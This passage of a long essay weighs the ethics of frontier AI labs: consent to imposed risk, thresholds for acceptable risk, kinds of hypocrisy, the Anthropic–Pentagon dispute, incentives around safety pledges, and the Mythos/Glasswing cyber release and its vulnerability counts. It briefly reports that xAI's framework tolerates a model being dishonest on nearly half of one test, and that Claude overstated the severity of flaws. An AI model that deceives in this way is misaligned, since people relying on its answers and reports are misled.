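One participant in the LessWrong exchange said that it isn't acceptable for AI labs to risk killing people without their consent, and that many of the people at risk aren't even the labs' customers. Nanda compared a lab to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. Pace answered that a surgeon needs the patient's permission. Doctors operate without permission in emergencies, but only when they can't ask for it. A lab that has years to put its case to the public can't easily use that excuse.

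Pace said he would consider a lab only "morally murky" if it loudly told everyone that it might be building a doomsday machine and that they should shut its industry down, and if it lobbied seriously for the shutdown. Nanda took this to mean that he and Pace now disagreed only about how good a reason a lab needs. Another participant said the announcement works more like a request for consent, because it tells people about the danger while they can still refuse.

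Nanda found this more reasonable, but he doubted that governments reliably express what informed citizens want. His doubt also counts against the labs, because the public's failure to object is poor evidence that it agrees if people haven't understood the danger or their government can't act on it. No single country's government can accept a risk of extinction for everyone else.

### When people may impose risks on others

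Every driver and every power station puts strangers at some risk, so individual consent can't be the general test. In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts instead from a right not to have others expose you to risk. Others may override that right only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to your advantage. For example, other drivers endanger you, but you may drive too, and your food arrives by road.

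Hansson's test requires that the people who bear a risk benefit from the arrangement, so it is not enough for the total benefits to outweigh the total harms. A lab could answer that everyone would gain from new medicines and economic growth. Carlsmith doubts that these benefits justify the present risk, even for people who care only about themselves. He thinks they would probably do better to wait at least a few years and get the same benefits more safely. If he is right, the current race fails Hansson's test, because a slower system would serve the people at risk better.

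William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, offers more practical conditions in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He says that nobody should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms wouldn't be enough, but ten times might be, if the people deciding are confident that their estimates aren't wrong by that much. He says they should also seek the broadest legitimate authority they can and have independent reviewers check their case.

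Saunders might have accepted the first nuclear test, because physicists had shown beyond reasonable doubt that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. He expects evidence about AI to be much weaker. If developers suppress a dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause, he wouldn't accept that as evidence of safety where a catastrophe is possible. He began working out these principles after a senior OpenAI executive asked, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release a system in the company's most dangerous category.

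By Saunders's standard, some people at the labs are greatly overstepping what they have a right to do. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee, has said that he works on making models more capable because he thinks this lowers the risk of extinction, but he puts the chance that it is a horrible mistake at around 25 percent. He is admirably frank, but that much doubt is far from the overwhelming evidence Saunders requires.

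A milder view places the burden of proof on those who would impose the risk. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) argues that people who want to build artificial general intelligence should have to show that the risks are manageable, but its argument doesn't imply a ban.

### If refusing leaves everyone in more danger

Nanda agreed with Pace that if only one company could cause extinction, and could remove the danger by stopping, it would be highly reckless for it to continue. Anthropic can't remove the danger by stopping, so Nanda wants it to do whatever lowers the risk most, which he thinks could include building dangerous technology. The same argument applies to Nanda's own employer.

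He compared this with nuclear weapons. Nanda supports mutual disarmament but not one country disarming alone. Pace wasn't sure, and thought disarming alone might be right if nuclear war could end humanity. He also thought a country that kept its weapons should at least campaign openly for everyone to disarm. A thread in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, on LessWrong, raises another objection to the comparison, which is that once two countries have nuclear weapons, neither wants to use them, while AI companies have a commercial reason to keep going further than their rivals.

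Carlsmith accepts much of both positions. He thinks that the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic might play a serious part in this, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living person. He says that in a wiser world, no company would be allowed to build superintelligence now. But he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down unilaterally in the actual world, and he took a job there helping to design Claude's character.

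His position is coherent, but it excuses labs only conditionally. If a lab may build something this dangerous only because others will, it should want the others not to build it. Carlsmith says Anthropic should be ready to support efforts to stop everyone from building superintelligence until people understand it much better, and that it may one day have to leave the race on its own. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible. Pace compared people who treat the race as inevitable to a general who says war is coming anyway and so never takes responsibility for starting it.

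One participant in the exchange thought a lab might race responsibly if it only released models that matched its top competitor's, immediately after the competitor did and at a slightly lower price, while lobbying for regulation under a robust system of governance. He didn't think any existing lab met these conditions.

### A number, and someone to set it

Any rule that permits driving and forbids doomsday machines needs a threshold between the two. Saunders thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom is probably too high. With 8.2 billion people alive, that chance amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths, about as many as tobacco causes in a year.

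The exact limit matters little if the estimates from inside the labs are roughly right. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, which is 250 times Saunders's figure. Someone who wanted a limit of 1 in 20 would find that risk too high, as would someone who wanted 1 in a million.

The accumulation of small risks matters much more when people apply the limit to single decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is 1 in 1,000 and each release adds a 0.09 percent chance of catastrophe. After 50 releases, a lab has imposed a risk of about 4.4 percent. Five such labs together have imposed about 20 percent, though no single release exceeded the limit. A useful limit would therefore have to cover the whole industry and give each lab a share. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved both how to define acceptable risk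 in a way that reflects actual harm and how to account for risk that accumulates across many developers.

People also disagree about whose lives to count. Nearly 1 percent of people die each year, so someone who cares only about people now alive, and expects AI to cure ageing, might accept almost a percentage point of extinction risk to avoid a year's delay. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk. Habryka, who rejects the first view, noted that if people kept accepting a 1 percent risk every year, humanity would probably go extinct within a century. The chance of surviving 100 such years is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

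The labs are badly placed to settle this because they profit from a high limit. Saunders wants people without a conflict of interest, including people outside the United States, to take part in the decision, and he wouldn't exclude governments or the public. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, suggests that Congress should act. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. It found that existing rules dealt piecemeal with matters such as privacy and consumer safety and didn't treat AI as an existential threat to humanity. California's SB 53 came later, but it still largely lets companies decide how much danger other people should accept.

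## Which inconsistencies deserve criticism, and what the criticism does

Dario Amodei has estimated a 25 percent chance that AI goes very badly, and he runs a company that builds it. Many people would call that hypocrisy. In *Reformative Hypocrisy, and Paying Close Enough Attention to Selectively Reward It*, Critch (2024) asked such critics to work out which kind of hypocrisy they see before attacking it. He thinks some kinds are good, and that attacking them can make humanity less likely to survive.

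### Critch's taxonomy

Critch imagines several labs that all say roughly that nobody should be allowed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without regulation. The labs differ in what else they say and what they do.

| Kind of hypocrisy | What the lab adds | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|
| None | There is no regulation, so we won't build AGI | Doesn't build it |
| Reformative | We are building it anyway, and we want regulation | Builds it, makes money and campaigns for regulation |
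| Erosive | We are building it anyway, and regulation is hopeless | Builds it and makes no effort to get it regulated |
| Dishonest (feigned abstinence) | Nothing | Builds it secretly |
| Dishonest (feigned opposition) | Nothing | Builds it openly and covertly undermines regulation |

Critch prefers reformative hypocrisy to erosive hypocrisy, even though both labs may be completely honest, because the reformative lab strengthens the norm that AGI needs regulation instead of weakening it. He accepts that many people would see very high integrity in the lab that refuses to build, but he doesn't think refusing is obviously better. A reformative lab can use the money and influence it gains from a dangerous activity to get that activity restricted.

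That last claim depends on consequences. Suppose a lab's campaign for regulation lowers the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point, while its products speed up the race and raise the risk by a full point. The lab is honest and reformative, but it still does more harm than good. Critics can use Critch's taxonomy to judge whether a lab is candid and which way it is pushing the rules, but not whether the world would be better off without the lab.

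A real lab can fit more than one row of the table. One reader of Critch's post thought better of Elon Musk after reading it. People had mocked Musk for calling for a pause and then founding xAI, but he had also lobbied Congress and state governors for regulation and supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Another reader replied that Musk had also helped start the first rival to DeepMind, and that this did a lot of damage. Both readers can be right. xAI's safety framework allows a model to be dishonest almost half the time on one test, so it doesn't look like the work of a company trying to raise standards.

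Anthropic's case is mixed too. Amodei's calls for mandatory testing and a slowdown are reformative. But when the company said in February 2026 that it couldn't hold back alone, Mowshowitz warned that endorsing "race logic and the impossibility of cooperation" would make others less willing to make sacrifices and embolden those who want to go ahead regardless. His warning amounts to a charge of erosive hypocrisy. The charge was fair in April, and Amodei's later campaign addresses part of it.

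### How a dishonest lab can pass as a reformer

A lab that feigns opposition looks just like a reformative lab from outside, possibly for years, because both build AGI and praise regulation. Critch acknowledges this and says telling them apart can take a lot of work. One warning sign he gives is that a lab keeps saying it will eventually be open about its position but never is.

Critics can get further by looking for a *costly signal*, an act that shows an intention because an actor without that intention would not make the sacrifice it requires. A speech requires little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be sincere or faking. If 90 percent of sincere labs and 80 percent of fakes would praise regulation in a speech, hearing the speech should raise the observer's confidence that the lab is sincere only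 from 50 to 53 percent. If 60 percent of sincere labs but only 10 percent of fakes would back a bill that delays their own next model, seeing the lab do so should raise that confidence from 50 to 86 percent.

Another reader of Critch's post asked what regulation a lab should call for if nobody yet knows how to build AGI safely. It's a good question, because a lab that asks only for "adequate" regulation can oppose any bill as inadequate without contradicting itself. Critics can test a lab's sincerity much more easily once it has named the rule it wants.

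### Whether these are hypocrisy at all

Some readers thought "hypocrisy" was the wrong word for what Critch describes. One pointed out that a person who wants higher taxes isn't a hypocrite for not sending extra money to the government. Another said that hedging isn't hypocrisy either. Critch partly agrees, saying that reformative hypocrisy arguably shouldn't have such a negative name.

The tax comparison fits a lab that wants everyone to slow down together, because one lab's restraint, like one person's donation, may achieve little. It fits less well if the lab says the activity is too dangerous for anyone to do. A factory owner who campaigns for a ban on dumping poison in the river while still dumping it is harder to defend than someone who supports higher taxes but doesn't donate extra money to the government.

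Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020), in *Timely Hypocrisy?*, note that "hypocrisy" used to mean doing what one condemns others for doing, and that people now apply the term to almost any gap between what an organisation says and what it does. Amodei doesn't fit the older meaning well, because he mostly doesn't condemn rivals simply for building AI.

The taxonomy and the tax comparison are little help in judging broken promises. The person who wants higher taxes hasn't promised to pay more. If he had, and friends had lent him money because of that promise, they could complain regardless of his views on tax policy. So Anthropic's defenders can use Critch's argument to answer critics who quote the 25 percent figure, but not those who quote the promise to pause.

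### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026, critics accused nearly everyone who had wanted AI regulated of hypocrisy. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk on March 3. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in their work for the Pentagon.

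Many supporters of AI regulation sided with Anthropic. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who had favoured government control of AI "is now opposed to government control of AI".

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had spent years calling for more oversight of AI, replied in 80,000 Hours' *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026). He thinks Andreessen reduced many questions to whether the government should have more control or less. People who want oversight also care about what the government does and how it does it. In Wiblin's example, someone who supports a fire chief's power to close streets for public safety can still object when the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes to reopen them.

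Wiblin also admits that some tensions are real. A person may believe that cities should decide on zoning but live under a mayor who blocks all new housing, so the process they prefer produces a result they think is harmful. Wiblin says noticing the conflict and weighing the two sides is clear thinking, and that reasonable people will weigh them differently.

This refutes Andreessen's claim as he put it, because hardly anyone had argued for government control of every kind. But it doesn't clear everyone he had in mind. No two cases are identical, so anyone accused of inconsistency can find some difference between them. A better test is to ask how they would have reacted if a president they admired had used the same label to force xAI to add safeguards. People who would have objected have a principle about how governments should act, and those who would have cheered are applying it selectively.

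Scott Alexander's reasons for defending Anthropic, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, show how the test works. He objected that the label was a defence against foreign spies and that officials shouldn't use it to destroy an American company because they dislike how contract talks are going. That objection would still hold if the company were xAI. He also said openly that he likes Anthropic because it is the most safety-conscious AI company, which would be no reason to defend xAI.

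People's original reasons for wanting regulation also matter. Those who wanted it to reduce the risk of catastrophe have little to explain, since removing limits on autonomous weapons doesn't obviously reduce that risk. Those who argued that elected governments, not companies, should make the big decisions have more to explain. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, pressed them on this, saying that even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian, and that he wanted elected leaders to decide it.

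Wiblin thinks Luckey's worry could justify ending the contract but not punishing the company. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to oppose it. The poll is evidence about the outcome people want, but by his own distinction it doesn't settle who should decide.

### Anthropic's warnings, and the other parties' consistency

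Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) makes a different charge, that Anthropic's own statements helped build the case for treating frontier AI like a technology whose spread governments must control. The US government then used the same logic to argue that a private company couldn't be left in charge of it. The analyst Ben Thompson similarly argued that if AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons, as Amodei has suggested, no government will let a private company set the terms for using it.

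Wiblin replied that a government with this fear would have dealt with the whole industry and asked Congress for new laws, rather than singling out the company that had done most to warn it. This is a strong reason to doubt that the fear explains the Pentagon's actions, but it doesn't answer Takshashila's point about effects. Even if a lab believes its warnings and acts consistently with them, they can give a government an argument the lab never wanted it to have.

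The government had a consistency problem too. According to The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential to national security*, Hegseth's department threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to train a Claude that obeyed military orders or to declare the company a supply-chain risk. The first threat implies that the military badly needs Claude, and the second that Claude is too risky to keep. Together they suggest that officials were looking for leverage more than they were responding to a danger. This isn't a contradiction in the usual sense, since negotiators don't have to believe everything their threats imply.

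OpenAI took over the work. Sam Altman said his company would keep the same two red lines, but jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon* reports that OpenAI let the Pentagon define what counted as lawful "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapons". If so, the red lines didn't limit the Pentagon very much, and the two companies' positions were less alike than Altman made them sound.

Anthropic's refusal looks like a costly signal, but its cost is open to dispute. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) notes that users prefer the best provider's model over lower-ranked ones only about six times out of ten, so branding matters a lot in this market, and argues that standing up to the Pentagon was "quite possibly worth the cost of the lost contracts". That weakens the signal somewhat, but Anthropic refused after hearing both threats, so it was risking far more than one contract.

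In August a federal judge in California set aside one of the two designations, but on September 25 an appeals court upheld the other, which rests on a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the legal definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case and that the government urged the court on November 18 to refuse. The judges were interpreting statutes, so neither ruling helps to decide who was a hypocrite.

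Anthropic's supporters can make Andreessen's mistake in the other direction. A commenter under Wiblin's article had seen many people become increasingly uncritical of Anthropic just because it was standing up to an obviously bad actor. The company's refusal to help with mass surveillance is little evidence of whether it was right to drop its promise to pause.

### Why people dislike hypocrites

Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that hypocrisy makes people angry because hypocrites deceive others. Someone who condemns cheating seems to be saying that he doesn't cheat. If he does, he has gained a good reputation under false pretences. Psychologists have also tested other explanations, including that people object to the inconsistency itself, to the hypocrite's weak will, or to the fact that he knowingly does wrong.

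The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the first of five online studies, in which 619 participants each read four stories, about doping on a track team, cheating on a chemistry exam, missing a team deadline and infidelity. In some versions the main character condemned the behaviour, and in others somebody else did. Some versions also revealed how the main character behaved. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only when they didn't know how that character behaved.

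In the second study, condemning bad behaviour improved a character's reputation more than saying directly that he didn't do it. In the third, participants judged a character who illegally downloaded music more harshly if he had condemned downloading than if he had lied about doing it.

The fourth study, the most relevant to AI labs, included "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it. Participants thought no worse of them than of people who did the same thing without condemning it. In the fifth study, confessing to a different wrong of similar seriousness didn't help hypocrites. A confession seems to help only if it corrects the false impression that the person doesn't do what they condemn.

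These results support Critch's view that open hypocrisy differs from deceptive hypocrisy, and they suggest that ordinary people already see it that way. They may also explain why Amodei's frankness about the dangers of AI hasn't placated critics of the 2026 rewrite. His frankness corrects any impression that Anthropic thinks its work is safe, but those critics are angry about a different impression, that the company would pause. By the logic of the fifth study, candour about the dangers wouldn't lead them to forgive that.

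The studies are limited here because participants judged invented people for fairly small wrongs. The researchers also told them the truth about each character, which nobody can do for a lab. Finally, the studies measure whom people dislike, and those people may not deserve it.

Other research suggests that candour can also damage a reputation. Huppert and colleagues (2023), as summarised by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), studied people who take nuanced but realistic moral positions, such as admitting that lying is sometimes acceptable. Observers penalised them even more than hypocrites. If people treat companies similarly, a lab that says "we will pause unless our rivals are reckless" may look worse than one that promises to pause and later doesn't, at least until the promise falls due. That would tempt labs to promise too much.

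### Words that run ahead of practice

Researchers who study corporate social responsibility have long disagreed about companies that describe themselves as better than they are. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) argued that gaps between what a company says and what it does aren't necessarily bad, because its public ideals can push it to improve. In their later paper, Christensen and colleagues describe four ways companies handle the gap. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite offers a rough example of each.

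- *Aspiration* means describing a future the company hasn't reached. The dated goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap are aspirations.
- *Deferment* means putting off the promised action. Anthropic kept putting off a detailed definition of its ASL-4 safeguards.
- *Evasion* means steering around an awkward past. The announcement that never mentioned the pause commitment did this.
- *Re-narration* means retelling the past to suit the present. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had "always intended" its policy to be a living document. Mowshowitz thinks it misleading to present the rewrite as a natural extension of that idea.

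Christensen and colleagues don't treat all four as manipulation. They cite a study of Shell, whose lofty statements about sustainability led it to talk with its critics and eventually change some of its practices. They also mention the chocolate makers Hershey, Mars, Nestlé and Toms, which declared their support for ending child slavery while cheap cocoa from West Africa still depended on child labour. They attribute the difference mostly to outside pressure. Ideals change a company when regulators, employees and critics take its words seriously and demand that it act on them.

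The evidence for this is mostly case studies and interviews. In interviews described in Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this*, an executive called public statements a "commitment device". People who manage corporate responsibility for a living have an interest in believing that talking about it works. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) warns that if a company keeps repeating ideals that contradict its practice, its staff can become disengaged.

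A gap between words and practice also isn't enough to tell us what caused it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies that faced the same pressures. When outsiders knew much less than the company, managers who fell short tended to do so deliberately, or "fake it". When outsiders wanted incompatible things, companies tended to "muddle through" without planning to deceive anyone.

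Frontier labs meet both conditions. Outsiders can't see most of the evidence about their models, and investors, safety researchers and governments want different things from them. So critics shouldn't assume bad faith whenever a lab falls short, and they have good reason to demand more access, since secrecy makes faking possible.

### A lab can follow its rules and miss the point

Everything so far concerns labs that don't do what they say. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's 2012 paper, *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, calls this failure *policy–practice decoupling*, where an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't follow it. The paper argues that another failure, *means–ends decoupling*, has become more common and more important. In this case, the organisation follows the policy, but the policy has little connection to its goal.

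Critics who apply the consistency standard will catch the first kind but miss the second. If xAI's model is dishonest on 45 percent of the questions in its chosen test, xAI has kept to its limit, but nobody should feel much safer. In a related case, Anthropic ran its biology tests as promised and still couldn't tell how dangerous its models were.

Bromley and Powell predict that organisations that can't easily tell whether their methods serve their goals will develop more complicated internal structures, reform themselves constantly, and often divert resources from those goals. Anthropic revised its scaling policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, which fits the prediction of constant reform. It also fits a company that was learning, and the number of revisions isn't enough to tell which it was. But Karnofsky complains that limits on data leaving Anthropic's systems may have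 crowded out duller, more useful security work, which is very close to the predicted diversion of resources.

This gives Karnofsky a better argument for the rewrite than most critics acknowledge. If a policy no longer serves its purpose, a company that keeps it for the sake of consistency is wasting effort. He still has to show that the replacement is more closely connected to safety, not merely easier to follow.

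### What anger does to beliefs and to promises

Criticism also changes what labs say next, a point Alek Westover raises on his blog, awestover. Westover, who thinks he was once too critical of Anthropic, used to attack Amodei for putting the chance of human extinction at around 25 percent while working to build superintelligence. He now says he is very glad that Amodei is open about it.

Westover ranks true beliefs with coherent actions highest, then true beliefs with incoherent actions, then false beliefs. A person who holds a true belief and acts against it can become consistent by changing either one. Changing the belief requires almost no sacrifice, whereas changing the actions might mean giving up a company. So if critics punish the inconsistency, they push people towards deciding that the danger is smaller than they thought. He adds that becoming consistent sometimes takes time, and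 that many of his own actions don't fit his beliefs yet.

Williams and Freund describe a similar incentive in Anthropic's old capability thresholds, which also penalized the company for admitting a danger. Such an incentive may be more likely to silence executives than to give them false beliefs, since an executive can keep his estimate and stop giving it to journalists, but the public would lose the information either way.

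Westover's argument has a gap, though. It isn't clear why people whose actions contradict their beliefs would ever change their actions if nobody pressured them. It's true that "sometimes becoming consistent takes time", but a lab could give that reason every year without changing anything.

Mowshowitz appears to argue the opposite, though he was responding to Karnofsky, not Westover. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky had expected people to be upset about losing the impression that Anthropic had made binding commitments. Mowshowitz read him as treating their anger as one more reason to stop making such commitments. He replied that the anger was what enforced them, and he doubts that missing an aspirational goal will ever look bad enough to have the same effect.

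The two arguments are compatible because Westover's is about stated beliefs and Mowshowitz's is about promises. Anger at a frank estimate discourages people from being frank, whereas anger at a broken promise discourages them from breaking promises. Critics can therefore argue that Amodei shouldn't be building the technology, and hold Anthropic to account for the pause, without criticizing him for stating his 25 percent estimate. In practice, they often treat the estimate, the development and the pause as a single issue.

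### When a lab will make a pledge

Even well-aimed anger has a side effect, because a lab can avoid being blamed for broken promises by not making any. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pledge earns a lab 3 units of goodwill, that the lab will end up breaking it half the time, and that breaking it costs 8 units of reputation. The pledge is then worth

3 − 0.5 × 8 = −1.

Pledging comes out at −1 and saying nothing at 0, so the lab does better by saying nothing. If critics also go after labs that make no pledges, and the penalty for silence is 2, the lab makes the pledge because −1 beats −2. More generally, a lab will pledge if the expected penalty for breaking the pledge is smaller than the goodwill from making it plus the penalty for silence. With these numbers, the lab pledges if its chance of breaking the pledge is below 37.5 percent when silence carries no penalty, or below 62.5 percent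 when the penalty for silence is 2.

But the chance that a lab breaks a pledge depends on the penalty, which is meant to lower it. Suppose the lab loses nothing by keeping this pledge in half of all cases and loses 10 units in the other half. It keeps the pledge whenever it would lose less by doing so than from the penalty.

| Penalty for breaking the pledge | What the lab does in the expensive cases | Value of pledging | Lab pledges if silence costs |
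|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Breaks it | 3 − 2 = 1 | Anything, or nothing |
| 8 | Breaks it | 3 − 4 = −1 | More than 1 |
| 12 | Keeps it | 3 − 5 = −2 | More than 2 |

A penalty of 8 for breaking a pledge is large enough to deter the lab from pledging but too small to make it keep a pledge when doing so requires a large sacrifice. A penalty of 12 makes the pledge reliable, but labs will then pledge only if the penalty for silence exceeds 2. Critics who want reliable pledges therefore need to penalize labs heavily for breaking them and also penalize labs that make none.

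A small penalty isn't a good alternative. With a penalty of 4, the lab still pledges but breaks its word half the time, and people who notice will give it less than 3 units of goodwill for the next pledge. If the goodwill falls to 1.5, pledging is worth −0.5 and the lab stops making pledges anyway.

A lab can also promise less. Suppose a modest pledge earns only 1 unit, but the lab expects to break it a tenth of the time. If the penalty for breaking it is 8, the pledge is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is more than either silence or the bold pledge. Anthropic appears to have done much the same when it replaced a promise to pause with reports and graded goals. The change is more honest, but it leaves the public with a weaker promise.

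The model leaves out a lot, including whether the pledge was any good and whether the lab cares about anything besides its reputation. Its most doubtful assumption is probably that critics act together. The people angriest at Anthropic tend to be those who once expected something of it, and few of them ever expected much of xAI or Meta. Their disappointment is natural, but it lets labs avoid much of the criticism by saying nothing. California's SB 53 helps a little because it doesn't let large developers stay completely silent.

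Critics can also vary the penalty with the lab's behaviour. Mowshowitz, for example, counted early notice in Anthropic's favour. A lower penalty for early notice gives labs a reason to provide it, as long as the reduction isn't so large that notice becomes an easy way out.

Rewards matter too. In April, Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong about Anthropic if it paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. The six-week delay it announced in November is probably too short to count. If the company extends the delay in January, he may have to decide how long a pause must be to qualify.

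## Whether outsiders can estimate a release decision's effects

Anthropic's 2026 release of its Mythos models is a good test of the consequence standard because the company announced its plan beforehand and outsiders have since counted some of the results. Mythos is Anthropic's most powerful family of models. The company says Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own.

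Anthropic first had models of this class in February, according to a post by Dario Amodei reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). On April 7, through Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone.

### A contradiction or a staged plan

Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, saw a contradiction in these events because Anthropic withheld its most powerful model from the public, called for an industry slowdown, and then "released that model anyway". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, also noted that the company had initially considered the model too dangerous to release.

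Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched one model under two names. The public got Fable 5, while Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. If someone asks Fable 5 about a sensitive cybersecurity topic, Anthropic passes the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had also said it would do something like this. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, it wrote that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and that it planned a general release once it had developed "far stronger safeguards". Releasing a model after meeting a stated condition is consistent with having warned about it. The slowdown Anthropic wanted was a joint one, so releasing a model on its own didn't contradict that either.

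Anthropic released Fable with safeguards it considered adequate only 18 days after writing that no adequate safeguards existed. The company had presumably been working on them for months, but outsiders had to take its word that they were ready.

The charge of inconsistency mostly fails, but that doesn't make the decision a good one. Judging it by its consequences means estimating what would have happened if Anthropic had instead released the model in February, waited until autumn, or restricted it to defenders indefinitely.

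### How far ahead Mythos was

Holding Mythos back would have achieved little if public models were already as good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

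The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, also found an improvement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the improvement was largest on simulated attacks with many steps.

These results mostly concern *exploiting* a flaw, turning a known weakness into a working attack. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was better at *finding* flaws. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited data transfer tool whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

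The evidence doesn't include a test in which an older and a newer model search the same code on the same budget. The closest comparison comes from Mozilla, which found 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. But the two versions contain different code, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

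Even a perfect benchmark would measure only what a model can do for a competent tester. To estimate the harm from an early release, someone would also have to know how many criminals would have used the model and how many of their attacks would have succeeded without it.

### What defenders did with the time

In May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. By October, the company was reporting that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure came from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

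A flaw that someone has found but not fixed is still dangerous, and outsiders can't see most of the partners' fixes. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that if a company such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly patches its own software, nothing appears in Anthropic's public records. Outsiders can follow only the open-source part of the project, for which Anthropic's figures for November 2 were as follows.

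| Stage | Open-source findings |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| Anthropic reported it to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers published a fix | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called this record a "staggering failure". VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted only the 217 entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed. Cornelißen prefers a count of 629, which includes fixes by maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report. Even so, maintainers have fixed only about 12 percent of what Anthropic reported to them.

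The main obstacle to reporting and fixing flaws is human labour. Anthropic says that checking findings by hand limits how many it can report, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down because they need more time to write patches. Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning project that cross-checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws, and 80 percent now have fixes.

Anthropic's models also exaggerate security flaws. Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave only 51.3 percent of the same flaws those ratings. Of 34 later reports that curl assessed or published, it rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities.

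VulnCheck thinks the danger was overblown too, because attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. This is weak evidence, since nobody exploits a flaw that defenders fix before attackers learn of it. One would expect a low number whether the programme was very successful or pointless.

A rough calculation shows how uncertain the benefit is. Suppose attackers would otherwise have exploited the fixed flaws at the observed rate of 2 in 442, or about 0.45 percent. They would have exploited about 3 of the 629 flaws fixed in open-source software, and about 580 of the partners' 129,000 if the partners fixed them all. The true rate could also be ten times higher, because defenders had a head start when the observed rate was measured. The estimates therefore run from 3 prevented attacks to several thousand, and some of those attacks would have done far more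 damage than others.

Others might also have found the same flaws without Glasswing. VulnCheck counted 2 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and more than 1,600 in November, which it attributes to findings sitting unreported while others discover them. Such rediscovery reduces the credit Anthropic should get for finding flaws but makes fixing them quickly more valuable, because attackers can find them too. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026), Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws reported from January 2027, partly because it no longer thinks independent rediscovery is unlikely.

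### How soon rivals came close

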